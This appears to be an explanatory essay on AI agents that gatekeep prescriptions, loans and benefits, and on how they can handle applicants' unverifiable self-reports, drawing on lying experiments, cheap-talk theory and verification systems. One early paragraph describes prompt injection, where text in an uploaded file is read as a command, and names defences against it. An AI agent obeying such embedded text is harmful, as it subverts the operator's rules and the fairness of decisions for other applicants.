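# AI agents that control access, and applicants who lie about themselves

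## When only the applicant knows the facts

Doctors, lenders and benefit offices set conditions for what they provide, and some of those conditions depend on facts that only the person asking can know. Economists call this asymmetric information, meaning that one side knows something relevant to the deal that the other doesn't, and can gain by misstating it. The problem is much older than AI, but it now concerns AI because agents make part of these decisions. An agent is software that uses a language model to hold conversations, look things up and take actions. Here, a gatekeeper is the person or AI agent who decides whether to grant a prescription, a loan or a benefit, and an applicant is anyone who asks the gatekeeper for one, honest or not.

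Three applicants will serve as examples throughout.

A patient six weeks out from back surgery asks for more pain medicine than his prescription allows. Records show who he is, what operation he had, which doctor prescribed what, and when a pharmacy last filled the prescription. But no record shows how much his back hurts tonight or whether he took the last box of pills himself.

The borrower sells food from a market stall and reports her income, most of it cash, on a loan application. A lender can check her bank deposits, credit file, trading licence and tax returns. It cannot see cash that she never banked, and it cannot tell from the deposits alone whether the money came from customers or from a relative. Even the tax return is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also her own statement, made earlier and subject to penalties if false.

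A claimant applies for food benefits and says she lives alone. If another adult shares her home and her meals, that person's wages usually count against her claim. The agency can ask for a lease or a utility bill and look for other people registered at the address. But nobody keeps records of who sleeps there most nights or who eats with whom.

A self-report is an applicant's statement about himself or herself. It is unverifiable if the gatekeeper cannot confirm it from any available source, at reasonable cost, when making the decision. Whether a self-report is verifiable therefore depends partly on money and time. An inspector could visit the claimant's flat, and an accountant could estimate the borrower's takings from her stock purchases, but few agencies or lenders would pay for that on an ordinary application. The patient's pain is harder to verify because it cannot be measured directly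 at any cost.

A gatekeeper that has to decide without knowing the facts can make two kinds of error. It can give access to someone who lied to get it (a false grant) or refuse an honest applicant who qualifies (a false denial). Either error is easy to eliminate if the gatekeeper ignores the other. For example, a lender that rejects everyone with cash income will make no false grants to market traders, but it will also deny every honest trader who qualifies.

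### Lies and other false inputs

Bad information reaches a gatekeeper by several routes, and a remedy for one route does little about the others.

Some false answers are honest mistakes. "Household" is a legal term in food benefits, and the claimant may misread it. Language models misread it too. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit. In its June study, models that could search the web and ask follow-up questions averaged only 55 percent on household composition. A claimant who asks a chatbot how to fill in the form could therefore file something false in good faith. A threat of punishment won't help her, because she doesn't know her answer is wrong. A plainer question and a chance to correct the answer will.

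When an applicant uses a stolen identity, every statement on the form may be true of the person named. The remedy is to check that the applicant is that person. This check is worth having, but it can't show whether the patient is exaggerating his pain, since he can do that under his own name.

A third route exists only because the gatekeeper is a language model. The model reads its operator's rules and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, so it can treat a passage in an uploaded file as a command, whereas a human loan officer would just find the passage odd. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Fact-checking doesn't prevent it, because the passage need not claim anything about the applicant. Engineers can defend against it by separating the applicant's text from the rules and limiting what the agent can do without approval.

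Checks for false identities, misunderstood questions and commands hidden in the file don't catch an applicant who lies about himself, because none of those problems is present. If he supports the lie with a forged document, the gatekeeper can at least ask the supposed issuer about it, but there is no issuer to ask when he only says that his pain is an eight out of ten.

### Base rate, sensitivity and specificity

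Suppose a gatekeeper has a test for lying, such as software, trick questions or a caseworker's hunch. Three numbers describe how it will perform. The base rate is the share of applicants who are lying on the point in question. Sensitivity is the share of liars that the test flags. Specificity is the share of honest people that it does not flag. The table uses invented figures: 1,000 applicants, a base rate of 5 percent, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

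| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 people flagged, 40 (about 30 percent) are lying. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of flagged applicants who are lying is bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c)). If the base rate rises to 20 percent and the test stays the same, the share rises to two thirds. A gatekeeper therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the test's accuracy.

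### What AI agents decide in late 2026

AI agents mostly prepare decisions that a person then makes, and lending is the clearest example. AI tools score business borrowers and draft the loan memo before bankers see the request, often at banks that have not updated their own rules accordingly, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). First Internet Bank of Indiana uses agents for compliance review of applicants for Small Business Administration loans. The review used to take eight to ten hours and now takes under one, a cut that PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) puts at 87 percent. For mortgages, Crosman (2026), in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, describes an agent at the bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data. AI may also be starting to make the decisions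 themselves. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that people have long made loan decisions but that this is now changing.

Automated compliance review and document checks rely on written records. They speed up the part of the borrower's application that a lender could always check, but make her unbanked cash no easier to verify. A banker may still sign, but does so after reading a memo written by software.

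State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah has waived its rules for a pilot in which a chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The pilot excludes pain drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, so the patient in the example could not use it. In July 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill order, but that the company behind the chatbot expected to drop that step soon.

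The evidence on benefits comes from Vals AI, which measures how well models guide claimants, not how well they rule on claims. The best model scored 76.9 percent in October 2026. Vals AI says state and county caseworkers still handle SNAP cases, so an AI gatekeeper for benefits is more a prospect than a fact. One result is relevant to how such a gatekeeper would work. Letting models ask follow-up questions raised their scores by about 24.5 points, compared with about 4.5 for web search, so the models improved mainly by getting more self-reported information from the claimant.

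### Whether people lie more to a machine

The base rate may change when software replaces the person at the desk. The most direct evidence comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018), in which students in Zurich flipped a coin ten times at home and received two Swiss francs for each winning toss they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but the researchers could estimate how much the group lied, because honest people should win half their tosses on average. If the group reports a share p of wins, the share of losing tosses that people reported as wins is m = 2p − 1.

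That share was 7.6 percent when students reported by voice call to an experimenter and 23.4 percent when they filled in an online form. It was 20.2 percent when they called an automated system that played the experimenter's recorded voice, and 11.8 percent when they typed to a live person, which was not significantly different from the call to the experimenter. So having a live person receive the report reduced misreporting, and a recorded human voice was not a substitute. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Cohn* (2022) gives simpler figures, 9 percent cheating with a person and 22 percent with an automated system. Pooling the two live conditions and the two automated ones produces roughly those numbers, but they are shares of losing tosses, not of people.

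Maréchal and colleagues attribute the gap to concern for social image. Honest tossing produces eight or more wins in ten only 5.5 percent of the time, so a report that high looks suspicious. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4 percent claimed that many wins, compared with 20.9 percent of those who reported to a machine. Reports of six or seven wins, which don't look suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. Nobody risked punishment, so students reporting to a person were presumably deterred by the thought of looking like a cheat.

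In a second experiment, new subjects chose between the call and the form after an initial round of tosses, and split almost evenly. But for each extra win they had claimed in the first round, subjects were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. A bank that opens an automated channel beside its human one should therefore expect more of the liars to use the automated one, apart from any effect the machine has on people who would have used it anyway.

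It is uncertain how far this carries over to an AI agent. The Zurich "machines" of 2013 and 2014 were a web form and a recording, and neither could follow up on an answer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews research which found that people cheat less beside a robot or a digital avatar than when alone, provided that it signals awareness of the situation, even if it cannot intervene. An agent that visibly follows what the borrower says might restore some of the restraint that is lost when borrowers fill in a form. Maréchal and colleagues cite two older comparisons of telephone and computer reporting that found no significant difference, although both changed the voice and the human presence at once.

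Research on medical interviews seems to point the other way. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues showed every participant the same animated interviewer on a screen. They told some that a computer ran it and others that a person in the next room did, and separately varied which was true. Among the 154 people whose sessions they kept, those who believed a computer ran the interviewer reported less fear of being judged (a total score of 16.5 against 18.6) and did less to present themselves in a good light. Whether a computer or a person actually ran it had no effect on either measure. USC Today reported that in a companion study led by Gale Lucas, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

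Both findings can hold, because people who don't have to worry about a listener's judgment are freer both to cheat and to confess. In Zurich, people could gain money by lying, and worry about the listener's opinion restrained them. In the medical interview, nobody gained money by hiding the truth, but it was embarrassing, and worry about the listener's opinion was the reason to hide it.

The evidence that people confess more to machines is weaker. Gratch and colleagues measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed, and the effect on self-presentation only just reached significance. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies published up to 2024 that compared an artificial partner with a human one. Moral engagement, which covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt, was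 0.38 standard deviations lower with the artificial partner across eight studies. Self-disclosure did not differ (0.03, nine studies). That average covers personal information of all kinds, so it could hide an effect limited to shameful facts. Gratch and colleagues, citing earlier work on computer questionnaires, expect the effect to be strongest for such facts. Some results point the other way, such as the one reported in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.

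The Zurich result is the closer match for a gatekeeper. The borrower gains money by overstating her takings and has little to be ashamed of. The patient might admit more readily to a machine that he drinks, but admitting it could also lose him the medicine. Neither the coin tosses nor the interviews tested a case where telling the truth was both embarrassing and likely to lose people something they wanted.

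An applicant can also lie through an AI assistant by having it file the report. People cheat more when they delegate in this way, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

### Four views of what the agent should do

People who design or criticise gatekeepers disagree about what an AI agent should do with a self-report it cannot confirm. Some think it should believe the applicant and grant the request if the stated facts would justify it. Others think it should grant only what records or other outside sources support. A third group thinks it should estimate from the applicant's answers and behaviour how likely a lie is, and decide accordingly. A fourth thinks it should remove the reward for lying, through audits (checks on only some applicants, before or after the decision), penalties, or terms worth little to anyone who does not meet the conditions.

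## The case for taking applicants at their word

An agent that believes applicants treats a patient's pain as eight out of ten if he rates it that way. If a claimant says she lives alone, the agent calculates her food benefit for a household of one. It can still check anything that a record would show.

Defenders of taking applicants at their word argue that most are honest, and that for some facts an applicant's statement is the best evidence available. They add that a person who lies is partly to blame for what follows, and that every demand for proof drives away some people who qualify.

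### How many applicants lie

One of the few direct measurements comes from medicine. In 2012 researchers gave a paper questionnaire to students in 40 randomly chosen courses at a large university in the southeastern United States. About 80 percent of the students enrolled in those courses, 2,349 people, completed it. Ninety-three of them (4.0 percent) reported that they had at some point tried to get a prescription for a drug they did not need, either to abuse it or to sell it. Eighty-two had wanted to abuse the drug and 48 had wanted to sell it, including 37 who had wanted to do both. Sixty-four of the 93 had succeeded at least once.

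Ninety-six percent of the students said they had never tried to deceive a doctor, although their age group has high rates of drug and alcohol use. Even among students who had misused prescription drugs, only 9.5 percent reported trying.

The true figure could be higher, because some students may have hidden what they did and the questions covered only drugs that the student did not need at all. A patient who reports his pain as an eight when it is a five would not count, though a gatekeeper for pain medicine would meet this kind of liar most often.

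A bigger problem is that 4 percent is a share of people, and a gatekeeper needs to know the share of requests. Someone who wants pills to sell may ask several doctors. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 people lie, and each liar makes five requests while each honest patient makes one. Then 200 of 1,160 requests, or 17 percent, are lies. The researchers did not ask how often the 93 students had tried, so we can't tell from this survey whether the real multiple is one or ten.

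The evidence on benefits is harder to interpret. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that about 11 percent of SNAP spending in fiscal 2024 was in error. That figure includes underpayments and the agencies' own mistakes, and it excludes lies that reviewers failed to catch, so the share due to lying could be higher or lower than 11 percent.

The students had also presumably lied to human doctors. In the Zurich coin tosses, misreporting roughly tripled when people filled in a web form instead of speaking to a live experimenter. If anything like that happens with prescriptions, an AI agent would face a higher rate of lying than the doctors did.

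### Why people believe by default

Most people already follow something like this policy in ordinary conversation. The communication researcher Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposed that people tend to believe what others tell them and that this serves them well. They start to doubt only when something makes them suspicious, such as an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts, a warning from a third party, or an obvious motive to lie.

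Levine (2026) says in *Automated Trust* that people do not consider whether a statement is true at all unless something triggers the question, so believing by default does not involve judging the speaker honest. He gives two reasons why this usually works. Most communication is honest most of the time, so a person who presumes honesty is usually right. It is also impractical to assess every incoming message, a job he calls "an unthinkable burden" in IAI's *When to believe lies*. Levine accepts that presuming honesty leaves people open to occasional deceit.

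When few applicants lie, believing everyone can produce fewer errors than using a lie test. The invented test from the previous section flags 80 percent of liars and clears 90 percent of honest people. With 50 liars among 1,000 applicants, a gatekeeper who follows the test gets 895 decisions right, compared with 950 for one who believes everyone, because the test catches 40 liars but wrongly flags 95 honest people. In the same notation as before, following the test produces fewer errors than believing everyone only if bs > (1 − b)(1 − c). For this test, that means a base rate above about 11 percent.

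This comparison treats a false grant and a false denial as equally bad, which they rarely are, but it shows why the base rate matters so much to the argument. A fairly good test does worse than no test if 4 percent of requests are lies, but better if 17 percent are.

Truth-default theory gives less support to a believing gatekeeper than it first seems to. Levine's claim that most communication is honest covers talk of all kinds, and in most of it the speaker has nothing to gain from lying. Applicants do have something to gain. An obvious motive is one of the things that lead people to drop the default, so a human loan officer who becomes more careful when a borrower states her cash income is behaving as the theory predicts. (Language models may lean towards belief for reasons of their own, which matters mainly for whether they could judge liars well.)

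### When the applicant is the best witness

The strongest case for taking people at their word comes from the treatment of pain. In 1968 Margo McCaffery, an American nurse, defined pain as whatever the person experiencing it says it is, existing whenever that person says it does. Her definition became a standard part of nursing education. It meant that nurses should stop overruling patients because of how much pain an injury ought to cause or how a person in pain ought to look. Two people with the same injury can feel very different amounts of pain, so a nurse who rejects a patient's report has to rely on her own guess, which is usually less accurate.

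Pain medicine has kept most of McCaffery's view. The International Association for the Study of Pain, the field's main professional body, revised its definition of pain in 2020. The revised definition describes pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, and its notes say that clinicians should respect a person's report of pain. The notes add that speech is only one way to express pain. A baby or a patient with advanced dementia can be in pain without reporting it, and McCaffery's wording, read literally, leaves such patients out.

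The larger change is in what doctors should do after accepting a patient's report of pain. In the 1990s the American Pain Society campaigned for staff to record pain as a "fifth vital sign," like pulse and temperature, and in 2001 the body that accredits most US hospitals began requiring them to assess it. Critics later argued that pressure to lower pain scores had encouraged doctors to prescribe too many opioids. In 2016 the American Medical Association voted to drop pain as a vital sign. In its 2022 opioid guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells doctors to weigh the drug's expected benefit, including its effect on what the patient can do, against its risks.

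These changes separate the question of whether the patient is in pain from the question of whether more opioids are the right response, which a gatekeeper can easily confuse. If the pain of the patient six weeks out from surgery really is an eight, he could have an infection or a failed repair, and the 2022 guideline advises doctors who continue opioids for a month or longer to make sure that they have addressed reversible causes. An agent that believes him completely therefore has a good reason to get him examined quickly, and perhaps to supply a few days of medicine until then, but it does not have to grant everything he asked for.

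The argument is weaker for the other two applicants. The claimant knows better than anyone who sleeps in her flat, but a neighbour or landlord also knows something about it. The borrower's income leaves traces even where no record covers the cash. Nobody could claim that her own statement is the best possible evidence, so the case for believing her has to rest on the cost of checking and how likely she is to be honest.

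### Blame, and the cost of asking for proof

A doctor who believes a patient's lie has not done wrong in the same way as a doctor who sells prescriptions, and American criminal law makes this distinction. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorised. A doctor who honestly believed a convincing story lacks that knowledge.

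When an applicant lies, some of the blame for what follows shifts from the gatekeeper to the applicant. That is a good reason not to punish a gatekeeper for being fooled, but a weaker reason to adopt a policy of taking applicants at their word, because shifting the blame does not undo the harm. About half of the students who had tried to deceive a doctor wanted pills to sell, and the people who bought them hadn't lied to anyone. Less of the blame shifts when the gatekeeper could foresee the lie. A lender that approves 10,000 loans on stated income, knowing that some of the incomes are false, can't treat each default as a surprise.

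The claim about proof has better evidence. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults there and found that more than 95 percent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many had not heard of the rule or were unsure whether it applied to them. The researchers found no significant increase in employment.

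Most of the people who lost coverage therefore probably qualified for it. The state required little paperwork, since enrollees mainly reported their hours through a website. If monthly online reporting can exclude that many eligible people, requiring leases and utility bills could exclude more. The result also complicates the case for taking applicants at their word, because people must still complete a self-report. If an agent believes a claimant but makes her repeat her report every month, she may still lose coverage she qualifies for.

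### What AI developers tell their models

The companies that build the underlying models have had to decide how those models should treat unverified claims, because a model can seldom confirm who is typing in a chat window.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. A model should not ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The Spec doesn't state the reason, but a liar can answer such a question as easily as anyone else. If a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods so he can watch for them, the model should answer in general terms, even though a thief could ask the same thing. OpenAI calls any later abuse "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and handles it through its usage policies, which allow the company to act against the user's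 account.

This is again the argument from blame, which OpenAI limits. Some content stays off limits whatever users say about themselves. In one example from OpenAI's rules on political persuasion, a man describes himself and asks the model to persuade him to change his vote. The model may give him general arguments but may not tailor them to his profile, because it can't verify who he is, and anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by posing as its target.

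OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to the August 2026 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The entry mentions no change to the presumption of good intent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position but explains it differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that setting, and to choose the response that would be best across the group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to grant even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. What a user says about himself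 still matters, since it changes who is likely to be sending the message. Claude can give more latitude to someone who appears to be a doctor asking about maximum doses, but it should remember that people pose as doctors. It should also scrutinise a claim that would loosen its behaviour more than one that would make it more careful.

Suppose that 1,000 patients, all six weeks out from back surgery, ask the same agent for painkillers in the same words, and their records look alike. The agent can't tell them apart, so whatever it does for one it in effect does for all. If 40 are lying, refusing turns away 960 people in pain, and granting gives drugs to 40 people who lied. Granting is better unless a false grant does more than 24 times as much harm as a correct grant does good. The agent could also choose a response between yes and no, such as a three-day supply and an appointment with the surgeon,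 which may suit the mixed group better than either.

Both documents let the business that deploys the model set stricter terms, and neither was written mainly for agents that control access. In the Model Spec, the presumption of good intent is a default that must never override instructions with higher authority, and the instructions of a developer, such as a lender, outrank a user's. If the lender tells its agent to count only income that appears in bank records, the agent should do so even when the borrower sounds honest. The documents' own rules matter where the lender's instructions leave a gap, for instance if they say to "consider all income" but don't mention cash.

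Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to hold itself to a higher standard for harm it causes directly than for harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. A chatbot that explains what a drug does leaves the user to decide what to do next, but an agent that issues the prescription or releases the money acts directly, so it has a weaker case for holding the liar responsible.

### When everyone knows that lying works

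Imagining everyone who might send the same message treats the group of senders as fixed, but a gatekeeper's policy affects who applies. Once people learn that a lender accepts any stated income, some who would never have applied will do so. If 960 honest borrowers and 40 liars apply, 4 percent of applicants are lying. If another 200 liars hear about the lender and apply, the share rises to 20 percent, even though the honest borrowers haven't changed their behaviour. This is the main objection to the believing view, and it holds even if most people are honest, because a small group of frequent liars is enough to change the mix of applicants to any gatekeeper they learn will believe them. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (2010), Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults about the lies they had told in the previous 24 hours. About 60 percent reported none, and roughly 5 percent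 had told half of the total.

The United States tried something close to this policy on a national scale in 2020. In March, Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover, such as freelancers and the self-employed. At first, applicants could certify for themselves that they were out of work because of the pandemic, without documents showing that they had worked before. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud across all unemployment programmes from April 2020 to May 2023 had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of everything they paid out.

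This figure covers more than the money lost by trusting applicants, though people often cite it that way. It includes regular unemployment insurance, where states could check a claim with the former employer. Much of the fraud also came from criminals using other people's identities, which is a problem for identity checks to address. The Labor Department's inspector general found $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments that involved Social Security numbers used in several states, numbers belonging to dead people or federal prisoners, or suspicious email addresses. States could have caught many of these by comparing records, and so could an agent that took applicants at their word only on claims it could not check.

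The GAO's estimate does support the point about who applies. Organised groups filed claims in bulk because they knew states were paying quickly and checking little. A survey of honest, laid-off workers in February 2020 would not have predicted the mix of claims that arrived in May.

Stated-income mortgages are closer to the borrower's case, because the applicants were mostly real people giving false figures about themselves. Lenders first offered these loans to self-employed borrowers with good credit who had trouble documenting their income, then offered them far more widely in the years before 2008. A lender could have compared the stated income with the borrower's tax records but often chose not to. In 2006 the Mortgage Asset Research Institute, a firm that sold fraud-detection services, reported on one such comparison for 100 loans. Ninety of the borrowers had overstated their income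 by at least 5 percent, and almost 60 by more than half. The sample is tiny and the firm had a commercial interest in finding fraud, but the result is still very far from 4 percent.

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, had much better data, from the loan records of a major national mortgage bank for 2004 to 2008. They found that borrowers with little documentation fell behind on payments more often than those with full documentation. Differences in what the bank had on file, such as credit scores and loan terms, explained less than half of the gap. The researchers attributed about half of the rest to possible falsification of income. Low-documentation loans could also attract honest borrowers who were riskier in ways the form did not capture, and they would account for some of the remainder.

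Jiang and colleagues also found that loans arranged through brokers performed worse. Brokers earned their fee when a loan closed, so they had reason to encourage borrowers to overstate their income, or to inflate the figure themselves. Many lenders sold the loans on and so lost little when a borrower defaulted. The problem was therefore partly that gatekeepers had stopped caring whether the answers were true. A lender that kept its loans would have noticed sooner, but only after making many of them. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that requires mortgage lenders to verify income from reliable records, which ended most lending based on unverified income.

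### Paying first and checking later

Defenders of the pandemic programme can argue, as mortgage lenders could not, that speed mattered a great deal. American employers cut about 22 million jobs between February and April 2020. Freelance workers had no employer who could confirm a layoff, and many had not yet filed a tax return for the previous year because the government had postponed the deadline to July. If a state had insisted on proof, some of them would have had no money for rent or food while it waited for documents. A home buyer who needs another week to find her tax returns loses much less.

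A state can also pay applicants on their word and check their claims later. In December 2020 Congress added a requirement for proof of past work, but it gave new applicants 21 days to supply it and people already receiving money 90 days, so states could pay before seeing the proof. This keeps most of the benefit of speed, and liars still risk being caught.

The weakness of checking applicants after paying them is that the money is hard to get back. By May 2023 states had reported recovering about $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, around 1 percent of what the GAO estimated had gone to fraud. Thieves who use someone else's name leave no one to bill, and an applicant who lied because he was poor may have spent the money. Later checks do more to deter future lies than to recover money, and how well they deter depends on the size and certainty of the penalty.

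They also need a fact that can still be checked later. An inspector can establish in June that the borrower had no market stall in March, and might learn from neighbours that the claimant's partner had lived with her all winter. But no one can ever establish how much the patient's back hurt on the night he asked. A doctor who sees him the following week can examine the wound and count the remaining pills. The count would show how many he had taken or given away, but not whether he had needed them.

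## The case for granting only what can be checked

If nobody can ever establish how much the patient's back hurt, a gatekeeper could leave his pain out of the decision. An agent that grants only what outside sources support would base the borrower's loan on her bank deposits and ignore the cash she says she never banked. It would treat the claimant as a household of one only if outside evidence, such as a lease or a landlord's letter, supported her claim.

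The argument for such an agent starts from a doubt about whether an applicant's word tells the gatekeeper anything at all.

### When talk costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. Economists now call such statements cheap talk.

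Suppose 1,000 patients ask for more pain medicine, of whom 700 need it and 300 want to sell it. The gatekeeper plans to grant the request of anyone who rates his pain at eight. All 1,000 patients then say eight, the 700 because it is true and the 300 because it gets them the pills. So when a patient says eight, the gatekeeper should still think there is a 70 percent chance that he needs the medicine, the same as before he spoke.

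Let p be the share of applicants who qualify, h the chance that someone who qualifies makes the claim, and d the chance that someone who doesn't qualify makes it. Among people who make the claim, the share who qualify is ph / (ph + (1 − p)d). When h and d are equal, that share is p. Asking for a more detailed story doesn't help if people who don't qualify can learn to tell it. The gatekeeper then has to grant every request or refuse them all, a choice she could have made without talking to anyone.

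This result depends on every applicant wanting the same answer. Suppose a patient needs somewhere between zero and ten days of pills, with every length equally likely, and his doctor wants to supply exactly what he needs. He wants one extra day as a cushion, but no more, because the pills make him sick. He can't credibly give her an exact number. If she believed the numbers patients gave, every patient would add a day, and she would start subtracting one.

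He can still credibly choose between two vague statements. In Crawford and Sobel's solution, patients who need less than three days say "a little" and get a day and a half, the average need in that group. The rest say "a lot" and get six and a half days. A patient who needs exactly three days would like four, and is indifferent between the two supplies because each is two and a half days off. Anyone who needs less prefers the small supply and has no reason to lie. If patients wanted two and a half extra days or more, the doctor would learn nothing even from the vague statements. The closer that extra amount is to zero, the more precisely patients can credibly report their needs.

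The value of a self-report depends on how closely the applicant's interests match the agent's. Someone taking a drug for high blood pressure wants it to work, so when he tells an agent that it makes him dizzy, the agent has good reason to believe him. It has less reason to believe him when he asks for something he could sell.

The theory also assumes that people lie whenever they benefit from it, but many don't. Even with the web form in Zurich, students misreported fewer than a quarter of their losing tosses. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments of this kind with more than 44,000 participants, who on average gave up about three quarters of the money they could have made by lying. If only one in five of the 300 patients who don't need the pills is willing to lie, 760 patients say eight and 92 percent of them are telling the truth, so the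 gatekeeper learns a good deal from the claim.

Those experiments mostly involved small sums and people the researchers had recruited. Cheap-talk models describe the worst case. If a gatekeeper believes everyone, its situation gets closer to that case over time, as more people who are willing to lie apply.

### When someone else reports the fact

The best evidence that outside reports change behaviour comes from Danish tax returns. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. Employers, banks and other third parties in Denmark report roughly 95 percent of personal income to the authority. The taxpayer alone reports the rest, which comes largely from self-employment.

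Taxpayers hid well under 1 percent of the income that third parties reported, but around 40 percent of the income that only they reported. The second figure is probably too low, because inspectors can also miss cash.

The researchers also tested whether people who choose self-employment are less honest. They added personal and social characteristics to their analysis and found that these explained little once they accounted for how much of a person's income was self-reported. It is therefore fairly clear that most Danes pay their taxes mainly because they are unable to cheat. The US Internal Revenue Service finds a similar pattern. It estimates that Americans misreport about 1 percent of wages, on which employers report and withhold tax, and 55 percent of income on which third parties report little or nothing.

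For a lender, this is a strong reason to prefer an employer's figure to a borrower's. It doesn't help much with the market trader, whose cash falls into the small category where the hiding happens. Her motives also differ from a taxpayer's, because she gains by reporting a low income to the tax authority and a high one to the lender. If the lender insists on seeing her tax return, she has to choose one figure for both, and inflating it would raise her tax.

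When an agent checks one figure against outside reports, applicants may lie about another instead. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that it had evidence of revenue they had not declared. Firms that corrected their returns declared more revenue, but for each extra dollar they also declared 96 cents of extra costs, which were harder for the authority to check. An agent that verifies the borrower's sales but accepts her word on her expenses should expect the same thing. It has to check every figure that matters to the decision, or at least notice which ones it is taking on trust.

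### How gatekeepers check now

Every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, which the law restricts because people abuse them. When a pharmacy dispenses one of these drugs, it reports the name, quantity, date and prescriber. A doctor who looks up a patient six weeks after surgery can see whether he has already collected opioids from another prescriber that month.

Buchmueller and Carey (2018) studied these databases among people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. In states that required doctors to consult the database, the share of opioid patients who got prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by about 8 percent, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent. In states that only offered doctors the database, the researchers found no effect. The effect was also stronger where doctors had to check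 in a broad range of cases and not just when they felt suspicious. That favours an agent that checks everybody over one that checks only applicants it doubts. (Companies also turn prescription histories into risk scores, which are a way of judging applicants and come up in the next section.)

The effect on deaths is less clear. Fink and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies and found weak evidence that the databases reduced fatal overdoses. Three of the six studies that looked at heroin found that heroin overdoses rose after a database started. A check can stop someone from getting a drug by lying, but they may then get a more dangerous one elsewhere.

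For income, the closest equivalent is payroll data. British employers report each wage payment to the tax authority on or before payday, and the benefits department uses those reports to calculate Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Employees therefore don't have to report their wages, but self-employed claimants must still report income and expenses every month.

Even accurate records can lead to a wrong decision. Some Universal Credit claimants were paid near the end of the month, and when a weekend or bank holiday moved their payday, they received two salaries within one assessment period. The system counted both as one month's earnings and cut their benefit, although the claimants had told no lies and their employers had reported every payment correctly. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions had acted irrationally in refusing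 to correct for this.

A regulator can also require checks on facts that applicants used to report themselves. In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council, which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, published guidance for pharmacies that sell online. Prescribers of weight-loss medicines must now independently confirm the buyer's weight, height or body mass index instead of relying on a questionnaire alone. They can do this, for example, in a video consultation, in person, from medical records or by asking the buyer's doctor.

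Doctors should prescribe weight-loss drugs only to people above a certain body mass index, but anyone can enter a higher weight on a form. The danger is greatest for buyers with eating disorders, who have a strong motive to do so. Unlike pain, weight is something another person can see or measure. The regulator has in effect decided that checking it justifies the cost of a video call, which pharmacies previously avoided by relying on the form.

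### The Utah renewal pilot

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI agent act on records of this kind. Its renewal pilot with Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, began in January 2026. The state's waiver holds only as long as the AI follows the procedure set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

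An outside company first verifies the patient's identity, which also stops him from collecting extra refills under several accounts. He then photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks the name on the label against his identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.

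The agent asks about his health only after that. It asks what he takes the drug for, whether it works, whether he has side effects or allergies, what else he takes, and what has changed since the last prescription. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

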